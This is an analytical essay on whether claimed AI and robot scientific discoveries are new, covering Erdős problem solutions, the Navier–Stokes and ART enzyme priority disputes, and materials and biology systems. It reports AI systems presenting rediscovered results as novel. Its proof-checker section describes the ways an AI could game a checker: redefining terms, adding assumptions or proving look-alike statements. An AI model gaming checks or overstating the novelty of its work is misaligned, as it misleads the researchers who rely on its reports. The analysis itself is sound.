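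Problem 935 was the last to be removed, because a comment posted online already contained the solution. The comment appeared after the cutoff date of the model's training data, so Aletheia could not have learned from it in training.

The four remaining results are modest. Problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems. Aletheia answered only one of several questions in each of problems 654 and 1040, and its answer for 1040 is short.

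Take a set *F* of points in the complex plane, and consider polynomials with leading coefficient 1 whose roots all lie in *F*. For each polynomial *P*, measure the area of the region where |*P*(*z*)| < 1, and let μ(*F*) be the greatest lower bound on these areas. Erdős and his coauthors asked whether μ(*F*) depends only on the transfinite diameter of *F*, a measure of its size. Aletheia compared two sets whose transfinite diameter is zero:

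- The first lies between 0 and 1. Every point within ½ of the point ½ is less than 1 away from all the roots, so |*P*| is a product of numbers below 1. The area is therefore at least π/4, or about 0.79.
- The second consists of two clusters a distance *R* apart, and includes the points 0 and *R*. The polynomial *z*(*z* − *R*) is small only near those two points, and the area is at most 2π/(*R*² − 4). For *R* = 10 this is about 0.07.

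The team's experts thought that none of the four results would justify a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises. They made their strongest claim for the solution to problem 1051, which they called "slightly non-trivial". People and AI systems later extended that solution into a separate paper.

Feng and colleagues suggest that rediscoveries were common because the solutions are so simple that they would have drawn little attention if a person had found them. They think it plausible that people had found even the four surviving results years ago, perhaps as special cases of a more general result, and had not considered them worth publishing.

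### Problems 397 and 1089

Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients, *C*ₘ = (2*m*)!/(*m*!)². Erdős asked whether a product of some of these numbers can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found an infinite family. For every *k* ≥ 3,

*C*ₖ · *C*₍₂ₖ₋₂₎ · *C*ₓ = *C*₍ₖ₋₁₎ · *C*₍₂ₖ₎ · *C*₍ₓ₋₁₎, where *x* = 2(2*k* − 1)².

When *k* is 3, this gives *C*₃·*C*₄·*C*₅₀ = *C*₂·*C*₆·*C*₄₉. The proof uses the fact that *C*ₓ/*C*₍ₓ₋₁₎ = 2(2*x* − 1)/*x*. Dividing the left side by the right side produces

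[(2*k* − 1)² / ((4*k* − 1)(4*k* − 3))] × [(4*k* − 1)(4*k* − 3) / (2*k* − 1)²] = 1.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found the same family of solutions to Erdős problem 397 a few weeks later. Someone then noticed that it was essentially the 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection problem, which a commenter on an Olympiad forum had called "too easy". A search for papers about the Erdős problem would probably not have found it, because it was a competition problem for high school students.

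Let *g*(*d*, *n*) be the smallest number of points in *d*-dimensional space that guarantees at least *n* different distances, however the points are placed. In Problem 1089, Erdős asked whether *g*(*d*, *n*)/*d*^(*n* − 1) approaches a limit as *d* grows. Aletheia showed that for *n* ≥ 2 it approaches 1/(*n* − 1)!.

The argument bounds the answer from above and below. Let *s* = *n* − 1 be the number of distances allowed. For the upper bound, a published theorem by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton states that a set with at most *s* distances has at most (*d* + *s* choose *s*) points. For the lower bound, take all lists of *d* + 1 zeros and ones that contain exactly *s* ones. The distance between two lists depends only on how many ones they share, so these (*d* + 1 choose *s*) points have at most *s* distances. They fit into *d* dimensions because their coordinates all have the same sum. In three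 dimensions with *s* = 2, they are the six corners of a regular octahedron. Both bounds grow like *d*^*s*/*s*!, which gives the limit.

Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had already answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Scientific American credits Gemini with finding that remark, but Feng and colleagues say their human experts found it. Aletheia's reasoning log contains no record of it opening the 1981 paper, but the paper's sequel, which has almost the same authors and title, appears in the log many times.

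Feng and colleagues call this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model reproducing knowledge from its training without attribution. They had read the logs for all the rediscoveries to make sure Aletheia had not copied the earlier solution directly. But reading the logs can't rule out that the model absorbed the solution in training, perhaps through some intermediate source. The answer to problem 935 is better evidence of what Aletheia can do unaided, because the dates mean that training can't have been the source, but neither answer was new to mathematics.

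### Problem 728 and the search that found nothing

On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI proof for Erdős problem 333 and said that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem fully autonomously. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had found that paper earlier in December. Barreto said this was the second time he had made such a mistake and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

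When he posted a proof for problem 728 ten days later, they did search for earlier solutions. Sothanaphan credits the search to KoishiChan, the user who had corrected the claim about 333. It turned up closely related results but no earlier solution.

The proof takes *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, so that the gap is *k*. The problem then becomes whether the binomial coefficient (*m* + *k* choose *k*) divides (2*m* choose *m*). Published solutions to an older problem of Erdős had shown that, for almost all *m*, the product (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)…(*m* + *k*) divides (2*m* choose *m*) when *k* is a small enough multiple of log *m*. Sothanaphan describes this as close in spirit to the AI proof. The older result already gives gaps of *c* log *n* for small *c*, because (*m* + *k* choose *k*) is the same product divided by *k*! and so divides anything the product divides.

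The AI proof extends this to every constant. The older statement can't cover every constant, because the product contains roughly *k* or more factors of 2, while (2*m* choose *m*) has at most one for each binary digit of *m*. Dividing by *k*! removes most of the excess. So the theorem is apparently new, but its contribution is narrower than "solved an open problem" suggests. Changes to the same argument then settled problems 401 and 729.

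Tao started a community wiki to record such cases. Summing up the record in a post, Tao described a trade-off between how much of the work the AI did and how difficult or novel the solution was. He distinguished four groups:

1. Solutions that an AI found alone, which were short and mostly followed a standard technique. In many of these cases, people found a very similar result in the literature.
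2. AI improvements to existing solutions, such as turning a partial answer into a complete one.
3. Moderately complicated and novel solutions in which people worked closely with AI tools that supplied key steps.
4. Difficult research papers written mainly by people, who used AI for code, numerical work or references.

In early 2026, Feng and colleagues counted eight complete and two partial solutions that AI had found alone and that they considered novel. Problem 281, one of the eight solved completely, later turned out to have been solved before by a different argument, so only the AI's proof is new.

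The number of open problems on the site is a poor measure of progress, because Bloom keeps adding to the list. According to a tracker by Willems, the list gained 229 problems between the tracker's first snapshot and October 17, 2026. Unresolved problems rose from 640 to 645 over that period, even though 224 more were marked resolved.

### The unit distance conjecture

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a result that did not fit Tao's trade-off. Erdős made the conjecture in 1946 about the largest number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *N* points in the plane. With neighbouring points one unit apart, nine points in a row have 8 such pairs, and a 3 × 3 grid has 12. Devlin's *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem* explains that Erdős used a carefully scaled grid to get more than *N*^(1 + *c*/log log *N*) pairs,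 for some constant *c* > 0. He conjectured that no arrangement could have many more, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number is at most a constant times *N*^(1 + ε).

The model started from a grid in a higher-dimensional space, whose symmetries put many pairs of points at the same distance, and mapped it down to the plane. The resulting sets of *N* points have at least a constant times *N*^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. This refutes the conjecture, but the factor *N*^δ does not reach 2 until *N* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised δ to more than 0.014, so that the factor reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points.

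Mathematicians were impressed, but accounts differ on what was new. OpenAI published comments from nine mathematicians with the result. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, called the construction "intimidating". Quanta Magazine emphasizes that nobody had successfully applied these ideas, which come from a distant field, to the problem before. Devlin thinks the model used approaches mathematicians already knew, and that the difference was that it assumed Erdős was wrong and worked hard enough to find a counterexample.

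These accounts can both be right, since the tools were old but their use here was new. Two later developments are better evidence than first impressions. Bloom, who had objected so strongly in October, wrote with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to this and two other famous Erdős problems were a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematics. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, also used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers, so the method was more than a lucky construction for one problem.

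### Why fame helps

Nobody seriously suggested that the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture had already been published. Mathematicians had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture, and a published counterexample would have stopped them.

One can put this roughly in numbers. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a published solution exists, and let *p* be the chance that a competent searcher would notice it. After *r* independent searches have failed, the chance that a solution exists is

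*q*(1 − *p*)^*r* / [*q*(1 − *p*)^*r* + 1 − *q*].

With invented values of *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, one failed search lowers the chance that the result is already known from 20% to about 11%, and ten independent ones lower it to about 1 in 4,000. Real searches are not independent, because people try the same keywords and ask the same colleagues. But specialists who write papers on a problem do much more than search for it, and anyone who solved a famous problem would have had good reason to announce it.

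For an obscure problem, *r* may be 1. A short machine solution that uses a standard technique should also raise *q*, because a person could easily have found the same solution.

An overlooked solution is also unlikely for most of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and mathematicians had studied most of them heavily in recent decades. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled five. It disproved problem 1, a 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It also proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, that every graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points, where *k* ≤ *n*. By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026).

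A problem's fame is good evidence that a solution to it is new, but weaker evidence that the ideas behind the solution are new. Bloom and Adamczewski warn that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may settle even a famously hard problem. The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is surprisingly short. Problem 571 is about how many lines a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph. Bloom considers its proof the most difficult of the five, and expects that it will take some time to work out how it relates to the substantial earlier literature.

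Comparing the machine's proofs with each other is easier, but still takes judgment. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 six times, and after a first look Bloom and Adamczewski counted three distinct arguments.

### Navier–Stokes and unpublished work

Even when a problem is famous, a rival may have a solution that has not been published yet. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

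The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

Buckmaster's ideas could have reached the model through his prompts, or people at OpenAI could have heard about the approach and pointed the agents toward it. Ruling out the prompts would still leave the second possibility. Buckmaster's account and OpenAI's denial of having seen the work don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can hear that a method is promising without seeing any of the work.

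On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force. It goes further than OpenAI's result but does not show what they already had in early September. Dated drafts from the two mathematicians would help establish that. OpenAI's instructions to its agents, and a record of when it chose the method, would help establish where the approach came from. A literature search could not have settled either question, because the alleged prior art was not in the literature.

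### What a proof checker settles

Checking the OpenAI proof by computer did not help with the dispute over credit either. The checker used for *FrontierMath Erdős* shows what such a program can guarantee. It compiles the submitted Lean file in isolation and requires the theorem, and every definition it depends on, to match a trusted copy exactly. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. An AI system therefore can't pass by redefining a term, adding a convenient assumption or proving a similar-looking statement.

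A proof that passes this check is correct for practical purposes. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Tao, points out that it remains open whether the formal statement captures the intended problem, whether the result is new, and whether it matters. Searching the existing formal proofs would not show whether a result is new, because Lean libraries cover only a tiny part of the research literature.

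In practice, resolving a formal statement does not always resolve the intended problem. In May 2026, a different DeepMind team announced that an agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems that people had written in Lean. Bloom and Adamczewski found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. In two of the others, it had settled only some parts or a variant.

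The remaining case, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. A set's density is roughly the share of all whole numbers that it contains. That share may never settle on one value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version is still open. Both proofs are valid, but someone still has to decide which kind of density Erdős meant.

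## Why does a successful experiment not prove a hypothesis new?

An experiment can show that a scientific hypothesis is probably true, much as a proof checker can verify a theorem, but it would give the same result if somebody had published the hypothesis thirty years earlier. Several well-known claims of machine discovery in chemistry and biology have had this problem.

### Adam and the orphan enzymes

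Adam, the yeast robot, worked on "orphan" enzymes. Biochemists believe these enzymes carry out a reaction in the cell, but don't know which genes encode them. Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, and used standard bioinformatics software and databases to propose candidate genes.

To test a candidate gene, the robot grew normal yeast and a strain without the gene, then added chemicals connected with the enzyme's reaction. If the chemicals affected the two strains' growth differently, the gene was probably involved. The robot could start more than a thousand such cultures a day.

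Ross King and his colleagues reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. They then looked up all 20 genes in the literature. Six of the hypotheses already had strong evidence behind them, so those enzymes were not orphans at all. Adam had treated them as orphans because its database was incomplete. Sorting the 20 hypotheses by both tests gives these counts:

| What the literature contained | Growth test supported the hypothesis | Growth test did not |
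|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for the same function | 5 | 1 |
| A different function that could explain the growth result | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 12 | 1 |

The growth test supported five of the six known hypotheses and 13 of the other 14, so a pass gave almost no information about whether a hypothesis was one of the known six. The team claimed only the 12 as new and sensibly used the six as a positive control, since a method that recovers known facts is more credible when it proposes unknown ones.

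The team also checked one set of results by hand. Adam had proposed three genes for an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. The team purified the three proteins, and all had the predicted activity. But one of the genes was among the six known cases, so the result was new for only two.

According to the University of Cambridge, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, who had helped build Adam's model of metabolism, then investigated why biologists had missed the other links. The likely reasons were that yeast has duplicate genes with overlapping functions, that some enzymes catalyze several reactions, and that some of the genes already had a different function on record. These reasons are useful evidence of novelty, because a gap in the literature is more believable when there is an explanation for it.

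King now describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through cycles of hypothesis and experiment. The 12 hypotheses support this claim, although the 2009 team called the knowledge "modest" and raised the objection that it was already implicit in how they had set up the problem.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to make inorganic powders. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

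The targets came from calculations that predicted which compounds would be stable. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients, robots mixed and heated them, and software identified the products. The targets were new to the system because the recipe models' training data did not include them, but most readers would take "novel materials" to mean materials new to the world.

The software identified each powder by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, which depend on the distances between its repeating layers of atoms. Rietveld refinement is the standard way to compare the measured pattern with the one expected from a proposed structure.

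Two metals in a crystal may take fixed positions or share the same positions at random. Suppose the layers are 4 ångströms apart. If they alternate between metals A and B, the pattern repeats every 8 ångströms, which adds a peak at about 11° with a common type of X-ray source. The random version lacks this peak, though both versions have one at about 22°. The random version may be an alloy that chemists have known for decades.

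In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 reported products, two more than the headline figure. They argued that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds the A-Lab reported making. They also found that the automated refinement was unreliable, and concluded that the work had discovered no new materials.

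Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could refine the patterns better than the software had, and that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defense of the robot, which planned and carried out hundreds of syntheses with little help, but it gives much less support for calling the materials "novel".

### GNoME and the limits of a stability calculation

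The same month, Google DeepMind published a much longer list. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) used a neural network called GNoME to propose crystals and estimated their energies with quantum-mechanical calculations.

A crystal counted as stable if it could not lower its energy by splitting into other substances. For example, a compound AB with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom is unstable if a mixture of A and AB₂ with the same overall composition has −1.1. Compared with the materials already in the databases, 2.2 million structures were stable. When they were also compared with each other, 381,000 remained stable.

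A crystal therefore counted as a discovery if it was missing from the databases and passed the calculation. But in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the entries contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, and many others were minor variations on known compounds. They also thought an untested compound should not be called a material until somebody had shown a use for it.

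Google DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736 according to the paper, or about one in 520 of the stable structures). This is good evidence that the predictions are sound, but weaker evidence of discovery, because each match depends on somebody else having made the crystal. The GNoME team could still claim to have predicted a structure independently, but not to have been the first to make any of these 736 compounds.

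A stronger objection to the claim of novelty is that a list built from these calculations can count one disordered compound several times. The calculations assign every atom a fixed position, so different ordered versions of the same compound can appear as separate entries.

### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with requested properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni and colleagues (2025) asked it for a compound with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. They chose one of the results, TaCr₂O₆, and had it made. Its measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the request.

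Juelsholt (2025) argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the compound was a disordered tantalum chromium oxide that chemists had reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

Microsoft knew that disorder was a problem. It noted in its announcement that tantalum and chromium were mixed in the sample, and Zeni and colleagues had written a matching program that treats ordered structures as the same if they could be versions of one disordered crystal. This rule is a better definition of "new" than the A-Lab's, but it makes Juelsholt's objection more serious, because if the compound was in the training data, the researchers already had the rule they needed to recognize it.

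A sample of the 1972 oxide would have had the same stiffness, so the experiment could be evidence that MatterGen can meet a request for a given stiffness, but it couldn't show whether the compound was new.

### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Biomedical hypotheses usually claim a new mechanism or a new use for a drug, which is harder to look up than a crystal. Google's Co-Scientist consists of several agents that generate, debate, rank and refine such hypotheses, according to King. Its most famous success, in February 2025, was a hypothesis about how certain genes move between species of bacteria.

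These genes sit in stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which travel with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how nearly identical cf-PICIs had ended up in very different species. Their experiments, then unpublished, had shown that a cf-PICI makes its own shell and can use tails from several kinds of phage, so it can enter several kinds of bacteria.

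Penadés gave the system a short background document and asked why these elements, unlike related ones, occur in many species. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements' shells interact with a broad range of phage tails. He was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

However, the material supplied with the question included a 2023 paper from Penadés's group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. The system therefore already had the finding that the islands steal tails, and the question itself pointed toward travel between species. Penadés later told New Scientist that all the pieces had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

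The system still had to go from the idea of taking tails to the idea of taking them from phages of different species. That inference is sensible, and the group had apparently taken a long time to reach it. But it is a much smaller step than people often imply when they say that a machine solved in two days what had taken scientists a decade. The scientists also spent part of that decade on experiments, which the system did not do.

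Those experiments were complete before Penadés typed his question. They show that the hypothesis is true and, because they were unpublished, that the system probably did not copy the final answer. They also show that Co-Scientist was not the first to have the idea. Google was fairly careful about this in its 2025 preprint, which described the system as recapitulating unpublished results.

The cases in the Co-Scientist paper, published in *Nature* on May 19, 2026, include drug candidates for leukemia. The laboratory tests came after the system's proposals, so the answer could not have leaked from a finished experiment. Someone still has to check whether other people had already suggested the drugs. In an earlier case, Co-Scientist helped to select drugs for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already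 well established as treatments for fibrosis and that the result contained nothing new.

### Robin and an eye drug from Japan

Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Co-Scientist. It combines two literature-search agents, Crow and Falcon, with a data-analysis agent, Finch. FutureHouse used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

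Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear more debris. People ran the laboratory tests it proposed, and Finch analyzed the data. One early candidate that worked was Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. In the next round, Robin suggested ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil also made cultured cells take up more debris.

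The 2025 preprint on Robin called this a novel treatment and stated that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. The claim is very specific, and it becomes weaker as one describes the idea more generally:

| Description of the idea | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration | None, according to the preprint |
| Ripasudil for an eye disease | Approved in Japan for glaucoma in 2014 |
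| A ROCK inhibitor for macular degeneration | Zandi, Nakao and colleagues (2015) |

In *ROCK-isotype-specific polarization of macrophages underlies age-related macular degeneration*, Zandi, Nakao and colleagues studied immune cells in the eye and proposed one form of ROCK as a target for treatment. Their mouse experiments dealt with abnormal blood vessel growth, a feature of the wet form of the disease. Robin's hypothesis involves a different route, through debris in the dry form.

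So it can be right to call ripasudil a new drug for this disease but wrong to call it a new class of drug for macular degeneration. A specialist who knew the 2015 paper might consider ripasudil an obvious candidate, because it is one of the few ROCK inhibitors that doctors already put into patients' eyes. The cell experiment can't show how obvious the choice was. It also doesn't show that ripasudil is a treatment, since nobody had yet given it to patients with the dry form as part of this work.

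### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system is harder to resolve because the earlier work was unpublished. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* credited Claude with autonomously discovering the system in phage DNA. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd set of repeats in bacterial DNA.

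Anthropic's scientists chose the subject, reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents then searched for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

One of the 20 was the system the company named ART. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes its three parts: a reverse transcriptase from unusually large phages, a partner gene, and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long.

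张 (2026), in *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, writes that the agent checked for novelty by comparing the find with known families and searching the literature before it passed the system to people as new. Human scientists then did the laboratory work. During infection of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats produced a set of separate short RNAs, which shows that the row of repeats is active in some way. The company's team had not shown that the enzyme itself was active, and did not know what the system does for the phage.

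Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, said his team had made the discovery first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) relays the account he gave the New York Times. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team called them "jumbotrons". They had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. They had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it.

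Mestre first raised the concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. In October he gave CNN a somewhat different account, which Recul summarizes. He called the company's result "essentially the same finding", but did not allege deliberate copying and said he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more likely that scientists' existing knowledge and direction had contributed more to the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

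Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. If correct, this answers the accusation about training, but it does not answer the claim of priority, because Mestre never said his team had published.

Some parts of the system were certainly known already. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and claimed only the repeats and the partner gene as Claude's observations. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". His remark would weaken the claim of novelty more if he meant the repeats, but it is unclear whether he did.

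The company's accounts of the human role also differ. Bot Mutiny quotes the announcement as limiting the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work", while chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report divides the work into a search without human intervention and a later analysis directed by the scientists. If the report is accurate, the claim of autonomy covers noticing the pattern but not most of what is now known about it.

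Other biologists thought that noticing the pattern was the easy part. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that the real discovery is working out what such a system does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing". Both views are compatible with Mestre having seen the repeats earlier.

### Which records could settle it

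As with the Navier–Stokes proof, no literature search could have found the alleged prior art. Other records could help, though each has a limit.

| Question | Useful records | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Copenhagen team know about the repeats first? | Dated notebooks, dissertation drafts, analysis code and Mestre's chats with Claude | Whether any of this reached Anthropic's search |
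| Did the chats enter the training data? | A list of training sources, the settings on the account, and a search of the data for "jumbotrons" and passages from the drafts | Paraphrases, or the same facts from another source |
| Did scientists steer the search? | The full prompt and instructions, earlier runs, and messages about why the team chose these enzymes | Hints the scientists had picked up in conversation and never wrote down |
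| Did an agent notice the repeats in the data? | Complete logs of all the agent sessions | What the model had absorbed in training |

Yoon and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude recognizing the repeats while looking directly at the DNA sequence, and they link this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. That makes it less likely that Claude was recalling a description of ART. But a model that had learned from somebody's notes that such repeats were interesting might well respond to them in the same way.

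Earlier runs matter because a team that tries ten prompts and reports one has steered the search, even if nobody intervened during the reported run. Anthropic could also rerun the task with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first discussed the repeats with Claude. If that model flagged the repeats too, the discovery could be explained without the chats. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because an older model is also weaker.

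The Copenhagen records are the simplest to check. An independent biologist could confidentially compare dated drafts with Anthropic's report and say whether they describe the same repeats and partner gene. That would settle who knew first, even if it remained unclear how the information reached Claude.

### Where each claim went wrong

The objections in these cases concern different things, and each calls for a different check.

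| Failure | Cases | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identification | A-Lab products whose diffraction patterns did not support the claimed structure | A crystallographer refines the patterns again |
| Known entity | Six of Adam's gene functions; MatterGen's oxide, if Juelsholt is right; the enzyme within ART | Search by gene or structure, allowing for other names and for disorder |
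| Known use | Co-Scientist's drugs for liver fibrosis | Search for each drug together with the disease and its main symptoms |
| Known mechanism | The tail-stealing in Co-Scientist's hypothesis; ROCK as a target in macular degeneration | Search for the mechanism or drug class, including in related diseases |
| Idea supplied by users | Part of Co-Scientist's hypothesis; ART, if Mestre's suspicion about human direction is right | Read the prompt, its attachments and the record of earlier runs |

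GNoME does not fit neatly into any one row. Its list probably includes known compounds described as ordered structures, but for most entries, nobody has made a sample that could be identified.

More laboratory work would correct only the wrong identifications. Correcting the other failures requires reading earlier work or finding out what the users supplied. Adam's team read earlier work before publishing, so it could report six rediscoveries as controls rather than leave others to point them out.

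## Can a machine be tested on discoveries hidden from it?

Adam's team could use six known gene functions as a control because they could look up the right answers. An examiner can build a whole test this way by choosing a discovery that people have already made, hiding it from a machine, and seeing whether the machine makes it too. Nobody then has to judge whether an unfamiliar result is new or important. Hiding the discovery is hard because the answer can reach the machine through the choice of data, the wording of the question or, for a language model, its training text.

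### BACON and Kepler's third law

The BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the late 1970s, searched tables of measurements for laws. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three basic rules:

- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, compute their product.
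- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

BACON treats each new ratio or product like an original measurement, so the rules can build on their own results. Kepler's third law states that *D*³/*P*² is the same for every planet, where *D* is the planet's average distance from the Sun and *P* is the time it takes to complete an orbit. Here is the search on four real planets, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years:

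| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.199 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.279 | 0.999 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That term rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies the two and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant to within 0.2%.

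The first version of BACON had easier data: three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, notes that the developers admitted these numbers were "contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". He objects that another formula fits them equally well:

*P* = (11/60)*D*² + (17/12)*D* − 6/10

This objection is weaker than it looks, because some formula of this kind passes through any three points with different distances, and this one gives Mercury a negative year. The objection does show that three points could not have identified the law without the program's built-in preference for ratios and products.

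A more serious problem is that people had already chosen the variables. They put the planets' distances and periods in the table and left out their brightness, size and number of moons. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) object more generally that programs like BACON start from hand-coded representations and so skip the work of making sense of raw data. By the time Kepler found the law, he had spent seventeen years on Tycho Brahe's observations and had tried to match the orbits to regular solids and musical harmonies.

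The problem is much easier when the two columns have already been picked out. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the distances and periods without being told what the numbers represented. Four of them discovered Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close.

Hindsight also affected the data for the law of refraction, which relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface. The team told BACON to examine the sines. Heeffer found that earlier scientists had mainly a table of angles from Ptolemy. For light passing from air into water, the table fits the formula (33*k* − *k*²)/4 exactly, where *k* is the incoming angle divided by 10. At 80° the formula gives 50°, while the true angle is about 48°. A program that used this table could have found a wrong law that fit it perfectly.

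Rediscovering Kepler's third law was not a blind test either. In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) write that they debugged the early versions of their program mainly on data for that law, Ohm's law and the law of refraction. If developers adjust a program until it finds a law, its success is little evidence that it can find laws they haven't tried.

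Black's law, which gives the final temperature when two liquids mix, is better evidence because the team had not built BACON with it in mind. The program added an extra number for each substance, which corresponds to what Joseph Black called specific heat. The team still supplied the masses and temperatures as variables. BACON's successes therefore show that a simple search can find a formula, and sometimes a useful new quantity, after someone has worked out what to measure. A failure would have shown only that BACON's three rules could not find the formula.

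### Swanson's unconnected papers

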